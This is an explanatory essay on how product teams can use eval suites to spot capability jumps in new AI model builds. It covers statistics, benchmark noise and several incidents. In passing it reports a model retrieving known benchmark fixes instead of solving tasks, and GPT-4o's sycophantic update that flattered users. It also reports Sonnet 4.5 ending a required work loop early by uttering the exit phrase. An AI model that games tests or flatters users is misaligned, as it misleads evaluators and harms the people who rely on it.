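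The to-do list reminders, which BestHub says Anthropic dropped with Opus 4.6, show how such instructions build up. In Claude Code's early days, a user might ask for the same change in 20 places, and the model would make five and stop. An engineer gave it a to-do list, and the harness kept reminding it to finish every item. Later models worked through the list without reminders. Wu now considers the list unnecessary for thorough work, although users can still use it to follow progress.

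Wu said on the podcast that at every model launch, her team reads the whole system prompt and asks whether the model still needs each section. For the 80% cut, the team also looked for instructions that were right about 90% of the time and wrong the rest. One told the model to always verify changes to a user interface, which wastes time when someone has asked for a quick fix to a label. Shihipar said the work "took a bunch of evals to build".

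In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Shihipar reported that staff who read transcripts of their own sessions found single requests with contradictory instructions, such as one to document code as appropriate and another to add no comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but resolving the conflict took effort. The old prompt told it to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. The new one tells it to match the comments in the surrounding code.

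The AI Corner attributes a more drastic method to Cherny, in which the team starts from an empty prompt at every release. He recommends the same method to users for their own instruction files. Wu and Shihipar instead describe a review of individual instructions, and their first-hand accounts are better evidence of what happened in this case. A team could do both by using an empty prompt to find out what breaks and then editing the lines it puts back.

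The model can still find some of the 80% that Anthropic removed from the text it starts with. Anthropic moved its instructions on code review and verification into separate files that the model opens when it needs them. Some advice about tools had appeared twice and now appears only in the tool descriptions.

Anthropic reports "no measurable loss" on its coding evals, which shows that the old text was no longer helping on those tasks. If the text had been holding the models back, removing it should have raised the scores. Shihipar calls the removal of examples extremely helpful but gives no figure. The benefit may be in things a coding eval does not measure, such as whether the comments suit the project.

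In its advice on prompting GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, OpenAI reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal tests of coding agents and cut costs by 33–67%. OpenAI picked the sample, and scores rose by much less than the prompts shrank. Old instructions may hold new models back only slightly on average, but a company still has to check its own product because a single bad instruction can block a whole feature.

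### Three builds of the travel assistant

Suppose the travel company has 20 tasks for each of four features and runs each task five times, which makes 100 attempts per feature. Only simple return trips are on sale, and the other three features are prototypes. The company sells tours at a lower threshold because a customer approves the whole plan before paying. These invented figures come from the current harness:

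| Feature | Pass rate needed to ship | Build A | Build B | Build C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple return trips | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Rebooking after a cancellation | 95% | 71% | 80% | 88% |
| Six-city tours | 80% | 8% | 14% | 22% |
| Visa application forms | 90% | 13% | 16% | 92% |

The supplier's announcement of build C covers programming and lower prices and does not mention forms. Nobody at the travel company has looked at the visa prototype since build A. But the script runs the suite overnight, and in the morning the visa tasks top the list of flipped results.

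The reason for the change is in the transcripts. A visa form has 40 boxes, which the assistant fills in from photographs of the customer's passport and tickets. Build A copied each box correctly about 95% of the time, so its chance of getting a whole form right was about 13% (0.95^40). Build C gets each box right about 99.8% of the time, which raises that chance to about 92% (0.998^40). Build A's forms had an average of only two wrong boxes out of 40, so an employee glancing at one form from each build could easily have missed the difference. The company still needs to run more attempts before it launches, since 92 passes in 100 could come from a true rate slightly below 90%.

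Build C completes 61% of six-city tours in the stripped harness, but with the old instructions it seems to have improved only a little. The main cause of this gap is the instruction to offer only direct flights. The old instructions helped build B, which scored 14% with them and 9% without them, but they hide most of build C's improvement. The tours stay in the capability suite because even 61% is too low to ship.

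The stripped harness also makes Build C worse at one feature, simple return trips, where its score falls from 98% to 91%. Without a reminder, it sometimes enters a nickname where the ticket needs the passport name. The company restores the reminder, leaves out the rule about direct flights, and reruns the suite before customers see the new version.

### How long it takes and what it costs

Descript has published the most useful figures. In its editor, users change a video by changing the transcript, and an agent called Underlord does more complicated edits on request. Anthropic's *Descript brings creative taste to agentic video editing with Claude* describes a suite of more than 100 test cases from real user requests, with an emphasis on difficult ones. A model grades whether the agent avoided damaging the project, did what the user asked and did it well, and the team has checked the model's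 grades against those of human reviewers.

When Descript replaced Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, all its quality scores rose with no changes to the harness. The team needed half a day from the new model's release to understand the model's strengths and weaknesses, the team's fastest assessment so far. Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by two Descript employees, gives a similar figure of under six hours per model change. In that time, the suite measures quality, cost, speed, errors and token use.

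These accounts come from Descript and its supplier, and neither gives the size of the rise from Opus 4.5 to 4.6. The 13–23% advantage in the case study is Opus 4.6's lead over other companies' models. Descript has also mostly tested single requests and is now working on ways to measure whole editing sessions.

Building an eval suite takes much longer than running it. Bolt, which makes an agent that builds apps, already had many users when it started building its eval system, and the work took three months. Anthropic says a team with evals can move to a new model in days, while a team without them faces weeks of testing. When someone in Willison's audience asked whether Anthropic would sell tools for building evals, Wu replied that tools were less of a constraint than the time customers take to write good tasks.

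The computing bill is easier to estimate, because it is at most the product of the number of tasks, the attempts per task, the number of harnesses and the spending cap per attempt. For the travel company, that is 80 × 5 × 2 × $5, or $4,000 per build. A company that cannot afford this could run every task once and repeat only those whose results changed, though it would miss some small improvements.

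Some teams keep a much less formal collection of hard problems. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, a published conversation with engineers at the payments company Ramp, Cherny says he gives every new model the same set of tests, and Fable was the first to pass them all. Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, gave Fable long-standing problems in the company's main codebase, such as untangling modules that depended on each other in a circle, and it made a lot of progress. He wants to know exactly which problems a model fails on because his staff should try them on the next release. Ramp has also removed supporting software "over and over again" as models stopped needing it.

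The AI Corner also says that a Bun engineer had tried the Rust rewrite with every generation of models, but Sumner's own account does not support this.

Collections like these take almost no effort to run and can reveal a large jump. They are worse at showing gradual progress, because a pass-or-fail problem doesn't show how close a model is to solving it. They also depend on one person remembering to try them.

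### Keeping the suite useful

An eval suite becomes less useful as models improve. Cherny's tests can now only confirm that a model better than Fable has not become worse. The travel company will have the same problem once a build passes most of its tours, and will then need harder ones, perhaps with ten cities or a traveller who changes plans halfway.

Replacing tasks makes scores hard to compare over time. Suppose a build passes 32 of 40 tasks, or 80%. If the company replaces ten of the tasks the build passes with ten it fails, the same build scores 22 out of 40, or 55%. Anyone who looked only at the scores would think the product had got much worse.

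The solution is to keep a fixed core of tasks and report its score separately. The core should range from easy tasks to ones far beyond current models, so that it stays useful for many builds. The company can add and retire other tasks, as long as it runs each new task on the current build before the next build arrives. Retired capability tasks can join the regression suite, and if builds always pass a task, the company can save money by running it less often. Later gains on SWE-bench Verified showed that a company should not declare a task set finished too soon.

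Somebody also has to be responsible for the suite. Anthropic tried several arrangements and had most success when a dedicated team maintained the infrastructure while product teams and specialists wrote most of the tasks and ran the evals. Anthropic also encourages salespeople and customer support staff to contribute, using Claude Code to do the programming.

User complaints are a steady source of new evals. Wu's team ranks the complaints by importance and writes evals for them in that order. Users dislike it, for example, when Claude Code finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue, or when it tells them to go to bed. Wu says the evals do not cover everything and the team is still not fully confident that a change to the prompt is an improvement. Descript also uses signs of user dissatisfaction to decide what to work on. The travel company could likewise save each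 request its assistant has to refuse, such as a passenger asking it to claim compensation for a delay, and turn the common ones into tasks before any build can do them.

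## Telling a real jump from chance and from a faulty test

When the travel company re-runs its suite on a new build, some tasks will go from fail to pass by luck even if the model is no better. Others may start passing because the grading changed or the model looked up the answer. The company has to rule out luck, and then faults in the test, before it can call a higher score a jump.

### Counting the tasks that flipped

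Suppose the company runs 40 tasks once on each build. The old build passes 4 and the new one passes 14. The new build passes 12 tasks that the old one failed and fails 2 that the old one passed, and both builds get the same result on the other 26.

If the builds were equally good, each of the 14 flipped tasks would be as likely to flip one way as the other, like a coin toss. Fourteen tosses have 2^14 = 16,384 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 106 have at most two tails (one with none, 14 with one and 91 with two), and another 106 have at most two heads. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is therefore 212/16,384, or about 0.013. Statisticians call this number a p-value and the calculation an exact McNemar test. The p-value is calculated by assuming the builds are equally good, so it is not the chance that they are. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of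 a real difference.

The table gives the p-value for several results on the same 40 tasks:

| Newly passed | Newly failed | Rise in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 7.5 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 2 | 25 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 10 | 25 | 0.10 |

Luck easily explains a gain of five tasks and a loss of two. The last three rows have the same rise in pass rate but very different p-values, because luck can more easily produce that rise when many tasks flip in both directions.

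*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so comparing results question by question removes much of the variation that comes from difficulty. How much this helps depends on how closely the two builds' results agree. If the old build passes 15 tasks and the new one passes the same 15 and ten more, the paired p-value is 0.002. A test that uses only the totals, 15 and 25 out of 40, gives about 0.04. In the example where the score rises from four to 14, pairing barely changes the p-value (0.013 against 0.014), because the old build passed so few tasks and the new one failed half of those.

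### Why a large jump needs few tasks

Miller also gives a formula for how many tasks a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 7.85 × V/d² tasks, where V measures how much the difference between the two models' scores varies from task to task. In Miller's example V is 1/9, so detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 tasks.

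That example leaves out the luck in each answer. With one attempt per task and the luck Miller assumes elsewhere in the article, V rises to 4/9. Detecting a three-point difference then takes nearly 3,900 tasks, while detecting a 30-point difference takes only 39. The formula is rough for so few tasks, but it shows why a suite can be large enough to reveal a jump and still too small to rank two similar models.

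With enough questions, a company can also detect differences too small to matter. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared open models with compressed versions of them. With about 20,000 questions, they could detect a drop of 0.3 points.

To save money, they recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, because these add nothing to the comparison. That is sensible for finding small losses, but it would also remove the unsolved tasks that a company needs to detect jumps.

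### How little ten failures prove

Product teams often rule out a feature after watching a model fail a few times. Suppose an old build fails a task in all ten attempts. A build with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. The ten failures are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26%. After 100 straight failures, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

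If the new build then succeeds twice in ten attempts, the company has no good evidence of a change (p = 0.47). The build would need five successes in ten to bring the p-value below 0.05.

The usual formula for error bars fails badly here. It estimates uncertainty from the observed pass rate, so a score of zero out of ten gets an error bar of zero width, even though ten failures don't prove that the task is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tens of thousands of small evals to see how often such error bars contained the true pass rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

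Miller recommends the usual formula, which requires a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues object to using it with fewer than a few hundred questions, and most product suites have fewer than that. They prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which put the upper limit on the success rate at about 28% after ten straight failures. Either takes a few lines of code. The paired test above avoids the problem because it counts the possible outcomes exactly, but it does not estimate the size of the change.

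### Repeating the attempts

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much chance affects agents' scores. They ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each set-up, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Scores from repeated runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up.

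Small differences early in an attempt can decide the result. In one case, researchers chose the setting that should remove randomness, but two attempts by the model Qwen3-32B still diverged after 93 identical tokens. One continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs that started from the same state.

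Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with 500 tasks, detecting a two-point improvement typically takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36, while a single run can be enough to detect a ten-point improvement. Chance has more effect on a smaller suite. The typical variation of 1.5 points they found would be about five points on 40 similar tasks.

Repetition helps most when combined with pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a tester runs each problem once and compares only the totals, two models have to differ by 11 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Either pairing or averaging many attempts reduces this to eight points. Doing both reduces it to between two and four, because pairing accounts for differences in difficulty between problems while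 averaging reduces the effect of luck in the answers.

Extra attempts at each question eventually add little. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, so after ten answers it is better to write more questions.

Five attempts at one task also count as one task, not five. If the company runs 20 visa tasks five times each, it should work out each task's pass rate, count how many rose and how many fell, and apply the coin-toss calculation to those counts. Closely related tasks need similar care, because ten tours that differ only in the names of the cities give much less evidence than ten different tours. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct error bar was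 three times as wide as one calculated as if the questions were unrelated.

### False alarms across many suites

A company that tests many features will sometimes see an improvement where there is none. Suppose it has 20 suites and the new build is no better or worse on any of them. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The exact paired test gives somewhat fewer false alarms on small suites. With 14 flipped tasks, for example, 12 to 2 is the least uneven split that counts as evidence, so the chance of a false alarm is 1.3% rather than 5%.

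The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 suites, the p-value must be below 0.0025, so ten tasks gained and none lost is still significant, but 12 gained and two lost is not. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Either method will miss some real but modest improvements.

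A company can also rerun both builds on the suites that seemed to improve. The chance that an unchanged suite gives a false alarm both times is at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which cuts the risk across all 20 suites to about 5%. The second run also gives a fairer estimate of the size of the change, because the suites with the largest rises in the first run probably rose partly by chance.

Running the same build twice shows how many results flip by chance. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% flipped when they repeated an identical run of a small open model on short questions. Other tests are much less stable. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which also uses the Holm correction, reports two runs of Claude Opus 5 on the same 18 flawed problems. The model rejected nine problems in the first run and eight in the second, but seven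 of the 18 verdicts changed. A company therefore has to measure the flip rate on its own test suite.

### Noise from the computers

Repeating a test will not reveal an advantage that one build has in both runs, such as a more powerful computer. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the computing resources. At the strictest setting, the system stopped any task that went over its recommended memory, even for a moment, and 5.8% of attempts failed from infrastructure errors. With no limit, such errors fell to 0.5% and the score was six points higher.

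Fewer crashes explain only part of this. When the engineers allowed three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the model could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, and it solved more tasks. In a similar experiment on SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

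Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than three points unless the set-ups are known to match. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, though they have not measured this. If the travel company compares tonight's scores with ones it saved three months ago, any difference may come from a change in its own servers. When a result matters, the company should rerun the old build alongside the new one.

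### Scores that rise without a gain in ability

Microsoft's *Track quality over time*, a guide for product teams, lists an unexpected rise in scores as a warning sign, because the eval "may be measuring the wrong thing". A real jump in an ability that nobody was working on will also appear as an unexpected rise, so a company that sees one has to find the cause.

A score may jump because the model found the answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects, so the original programmers' fix is often online or in the project's history. The code-editor company Cursor used an agent to read records of attempts at the benchmark, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes. After Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's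 own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus 4.8 lost about a sixth of its successes, much less than one might expect from the 63% figure, so it could apparently solve most of the problems it had looked up. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate research, such as reading documentation. Even so, a build merely better at searching could gain many points on a test like this. Checking whether a model memorised answers in training would not detect this, because the model finds the answers during the test.

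Faulty tasks make such scores even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some graders reject correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mention, and others accept incomplete solutions. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient graders would explain some of those passes, and copied fixes could explain others. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, on which Mythos Preview had beaten Opus 4.6 by 24 points.

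Leaving tasks out can also change a score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. A model that solves 334 problems scores 70% out of 477 but 67% out of 500.

### The two builds of GPT-4

The best-known dispute about a change in scores concerned an apparent fall. In July 2023 many users were complaining that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 builds of the model. Each build was asked to think step by step and say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March build to 2.4% for the June build. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

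Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied the same month in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March build nearly always called a number prime and the June build nearly always called it composite. Neither build was checking for factors. The March build listed the possible factors and then stated, without testing them, that none divided the number. In the programming test, the June build put formatting marks around its code, which made the grader reject the whole answer. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the paper gave no evidence of a loss of capability.

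Chen and colleagues revised the paper that autumn. On 500 primes and 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March build to 51.1% for the June build. If the March build did as well on primes as it had in the first version of the paper, it must have identified about 70% of the composites correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that it nearly always answers "prime". The choice of numbers may explain the discrepancy, because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with any factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise. The March build therefore seems to have had a modest skill that the June build did not show.

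Another test in the revised paper suggests why. The builds had to count "happy" numbers, which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits. Without an instruction to reason step by step, the March build scored 27.0% and the June build 32.0%. With the instruction, the March build rose to 83.6% and the June build only to 35.2%. On the prime numbers, the June build had not followed the same instruction, and its answers averaged about four characters, compared with 821 for the March build. Most of the fall thus came from a change in how much the model reasoned before answering.

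Removing the formatting marks from the code reversed the result of the programming test. The March build still scored 52%, but the June build scored 70%, a gain of 18 points instead of the 42-point fall measured with the strict grader. Whether that gain reflects a real improvement depends on how many of the 50 problems only one build solved, which can't be worked out from the totals. The p-value is 0.004 if the June build solved nine problems that the March build had missed and lost none, but 0.08 if it gained 15 and lost six.

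The paper also contains an apparent jump of the opposite kind. In a ready-made harness for answering questions from Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The March build found some of the right answers but did not write them in the format the harness required, so the harness returned an error. At least part of the rise therefore reflects product overhang in the March build, not a gain in ability.

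Narayanan and Kapoor showed that the evidence for a decline was weak, but not that the June build could still do everything the March build could. They argued that capabilities come from pretraining, which companies never repeat for an existing model, and that later training mostly changes behaviour. In October slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

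For a company with a product on the market, a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The travel assistant will fail if a new build wraps its booking details in extra text, and will keep failing until an engineer changes the prompt or the harness. Chen and colleagues at least knew they were comparing two builds, because OpenAI had dated them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a later study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a model name that OpenAI can redirect to a newer version. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. A company that wants to know which build it is testing should request a dated one if the supplier offers it.

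## Whether a team needs evals to notice

Cherny learned that Claude could operate his computer by asking it what music he was listening to. He had no eval. The argument that a team needs evals anyway has four premises:

1. New builds change in ways that an existing product does not show.
2. Everyday use consists mostly of tasks that already work.
3. A suite that a team keeps and re-runs can include tasks that do not work yet.
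4. Running the suite costs less than finding out late.

The conclusion is that a team without an eval suite will usually notice a new ability late. The premise about cost doesn't support this, because it concerns whether a suite is worth having. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that only a suite makes people retry tasks that once failed. Several of the objections are to that assumption.

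### What a product hides

A product can hide an ability completely. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert gives an extreme example in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. In one game from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a harness built for it by hand.

But ordinary use reveals some changes. Lambert had tried several versions of OpenAI's Codex models for everyday computer work, and they regularly failed at simple git operations, such as creating a new branch. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February 2026, he could tell within days that it was much better at them. He noticed because the product already let the model attempt these operations and he kept asking for them. The first premise is therefore true mainly of features that a product lacks, or handles so badly that people avoid them.

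### Whether skilled use is enough

Some of the evidence that everyday use consists of tasks that already work comes from Willison (2025). *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* describes how he spent two days of a weekend in November 2025 using a preview of the model to work on a new release of one of his programs. Opus 4.5 did most of the work, which changed 39 files. The preview expired at 8 p.m. on Sunday with a few jobs left, so he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace".

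He concluded only that his work had not shown a difference between the models, not that they were equally good. He had chosen the jobs because the release needed them, and both models could do them. He used to keep a collection of tasks that the best models could not quite do, but models had since solved them and he had not replaced them. Six weeks later he described the same model as part of an inflection point.

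Other programmers took longer to say so in public. In *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*, Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote on 26 February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December". The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software firm, dated the change to November. He started finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or longer. These projects served as a stock of unsolved tasks, but Ford was looking back from February and may not have recognised the change at the time.

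One objection is that skilled people don't need an eval suite to notice a jump, because they try hard things anyway. Claude Code's development supports this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first improved through feedback from staff and outside users. The team added evals later, first for narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering. Shihipar told Willison that the tool Claude uses to ask the user a question is hard to evaluate, and that the team relied mostly on using it themselves. Anthropic still releases a Claude Code feature only if enough of its own staff start using it and keep using it.

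Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer in Anthropic's Labs group, goes further in Frontier Systems' *Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic*, a recorded question-and-answer session for students. He compares teams that refuse to ship without an eval to junior engineers who think they need 20 unit tests, when a senior engineer would ask what gives the necessary signal. He says "many great things" have shipped without an eval. He still uses evals himself and considers a well-built one extremely valuable.

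His advice is about when a product is ready to ship, not about noticing that a build has changed. For noticing changes, his own work looks a lot like re-running a suite. He was trying to get Claude to write software for hours without supervision, but Sonnet 4.5 kept trying to stop early. When he told it not to exit the loop until it had said a particular phrase, it replied that it could not in good faith say the phrase, and the loop ended because the reply contained the phrase. His team's harness also had to clear the model's context periodically and start afresh. With Opus 4.5, he found that he could drop the resets and let the harness summarise earlier work when the context filled up.

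Rajasekaran found such things out by starting runs in the evening, reading the transcripts the next morning and listing 10 or 12 faults. He returned to the same hard task with new models and judged the results himself, without an automatic score.

So skilled use can replace much of an eval suite, but only if the skilled person keeps trying tasks that models fail. Willison is very practised, and he still missed the difference when he had no such tasks. The informal method is also hard to extend. One engineer can read a few long transcripts a day for one project, but not for the travel company's four features in two harnesses, and the team loses that engineer's knowledge when they leave.

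### Abilities nobody has imagined

Nobody can write a test for an ability they have not imagined. Users may find the ability first, as they did with the one behind Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

Anthropic expected developers to use Claude Code for coding. They did, and then "quickly began using it for almost everything else", according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026). VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* gives holiday research as an example. Anthropic built Cowork on the same foundations for people who do not program. Once the user gives it access to a folder, Claude can sort downloads, turn screenshots of receipts into a spreadsheet or draft a report from scattered notes. In the announcement, Anthropic tells customers to "try things you don't expect to work".

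A suite of programming tasks would not have revealed any of this, so the objection is correct. But users can improvise like this only if the product is flexible and they have spare time. Claude Code lets the model run almost any command on the user's computer, so a developer could ask it to plan a holiday even though Anthropic had built nothing for holidays. A booking page with three buttons would not let customers find new uses for it. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) links Claude Code's surge in popularity in the winter of 2025–26 to the free time people had to try it.

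This was not fast either, since Cowork appeared in January 2026, 11 months after Claude Code. Anthropic has not said when it first noticed the pattern. It is also unclear whether ability jumped, because users may have discovered something that earlier builds could already do.

Developers, like their customers, can be unaware of what a model can do. Rajasekaran says that until someone at Anthropic has an idea and puts in the work, "no one necessarily knows for sure" that a model can do something in a given harness. When he shared his results on long-running agents, many colleagues revised their view of what the models could do.

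A team can reduce the problem by writing tasks around what customers want instead of what models might be able to do. If the travel company's suite includes completing a visa form from photographs, a build that can read a faded passport stamp will pass more often, and someone reading the transcripts will find out why, even if nobody had imagined that skill. This helps only with goals the company has thought of. For the rest, it needs people who play with new builds. What they find can then go into the suite so that nobody has to rediscover it.

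### When scores mislead

Goedecke calls evals largely unreliable because good scores help an AI company's valuation, which gives the company a strong reason to aim for them. Even if it never trains on the test, it can train on similar material. He is fairly confident that no big AI company would release a model that didn't beat competitors on some set of evals. If so, a good set of scores cannot distinguish a strong model from a weak one, because every new model is released with one. He also says public tests cover little of a programmer's work. SWE-bench, for example, uses only Python.

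Lambert reached a similar view by comparing Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out on 5 February 2026. In Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), he writes that he barely looked at their scores. The differences on the headline benchmarks were tiny and did not settle which model to use. After several days with both, he thought Codex had a slight edge in finding and fixing bugs. But he could trust Claude with a vague request to tidy up a branch of code and submit it, while Codex might skip files or put things in strange places.

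Small differences in benchmark scores may also be due to chance. While developing the open model Olmo 3, Lambert and his colleagues ran 14 models three times each on a range of benchmarks. On most reasoning tests, the standard deviation between runs was 0.25 to 1.5 points. Lambert treats a one-point gap between the scores in two companies' press releases as noise.

These criticisms mostly concern public benchmarks and close comparisons between rival models. A product team has an easier problem, because it is looking for large changes between successive builds on its own tasks. AI companies aren't training their models to pass the travel company's visa tasks. A team could also test much of what Lambert noticed, for example by giving each model 20 untidy branches and counting the files it skips. Lambert himself tells people to run their own evals for decisions that matter.

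Private evals can still mislead. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), which introduces a talk by Michele Catasta of the coding company Replit, says that most teams "can't build evals that predict" how a model will perform in production, but gives no figures. Replit responded with a benchmark that checks whether the app its agent builds actually works.

The clearest failure of a developer's own tests was OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the usual evals had looked good, as had an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the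 model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the evals and the A/B test and launched. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI had no deployment eval for sycophancy, so its good eval scores measured other things. The A/B test was misleading, because flattery can please users. In this case the testers' impressions were better evidence than the evals or the A/B test, and OpenAI has since said it will block launches based on such impressions even when the metrics look good.

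### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

A year later, Anthropic missed a decline in its own coding tool. Users began complaining in early March 2026 that Claude Code had got worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. It found that Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing straight away, and that it made more mistakes. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Cherny replied that the company had lowered a default setting because users had complained about token use, and that Laurenzo had probably misread part of her data. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported another theory, that people had got used to a model that once seemed magical.

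On 23 April the company published a postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
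| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's evals showed that the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and told users with a notice in the program. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it at medium. After a month, the company reversed the change. Its evals had detected the loss of intelligence, but it had misjudged how much users would mind.

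The bug was harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, to save money, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. This bug could explain why a Microsoft researcher quoted by Nolan found Claude "extremely sloppy" even with effort set to the maximum.

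Anthropic added the instruction to write less when it released Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no regressions. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

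Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like ordinary grumbling at first, and neither internal use nor evals initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. If a change might reduce intelligence, it will test the change for longer and release it gradually. More of its staff will also use the public version, instead of the one many had been using to test new features.

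The product layer caused this unnoticed decline, and the API was unaffected. Opus 4.6 was as capable in late March as in February, but it could do less in Claude Code, so product overhang grew without a new model.

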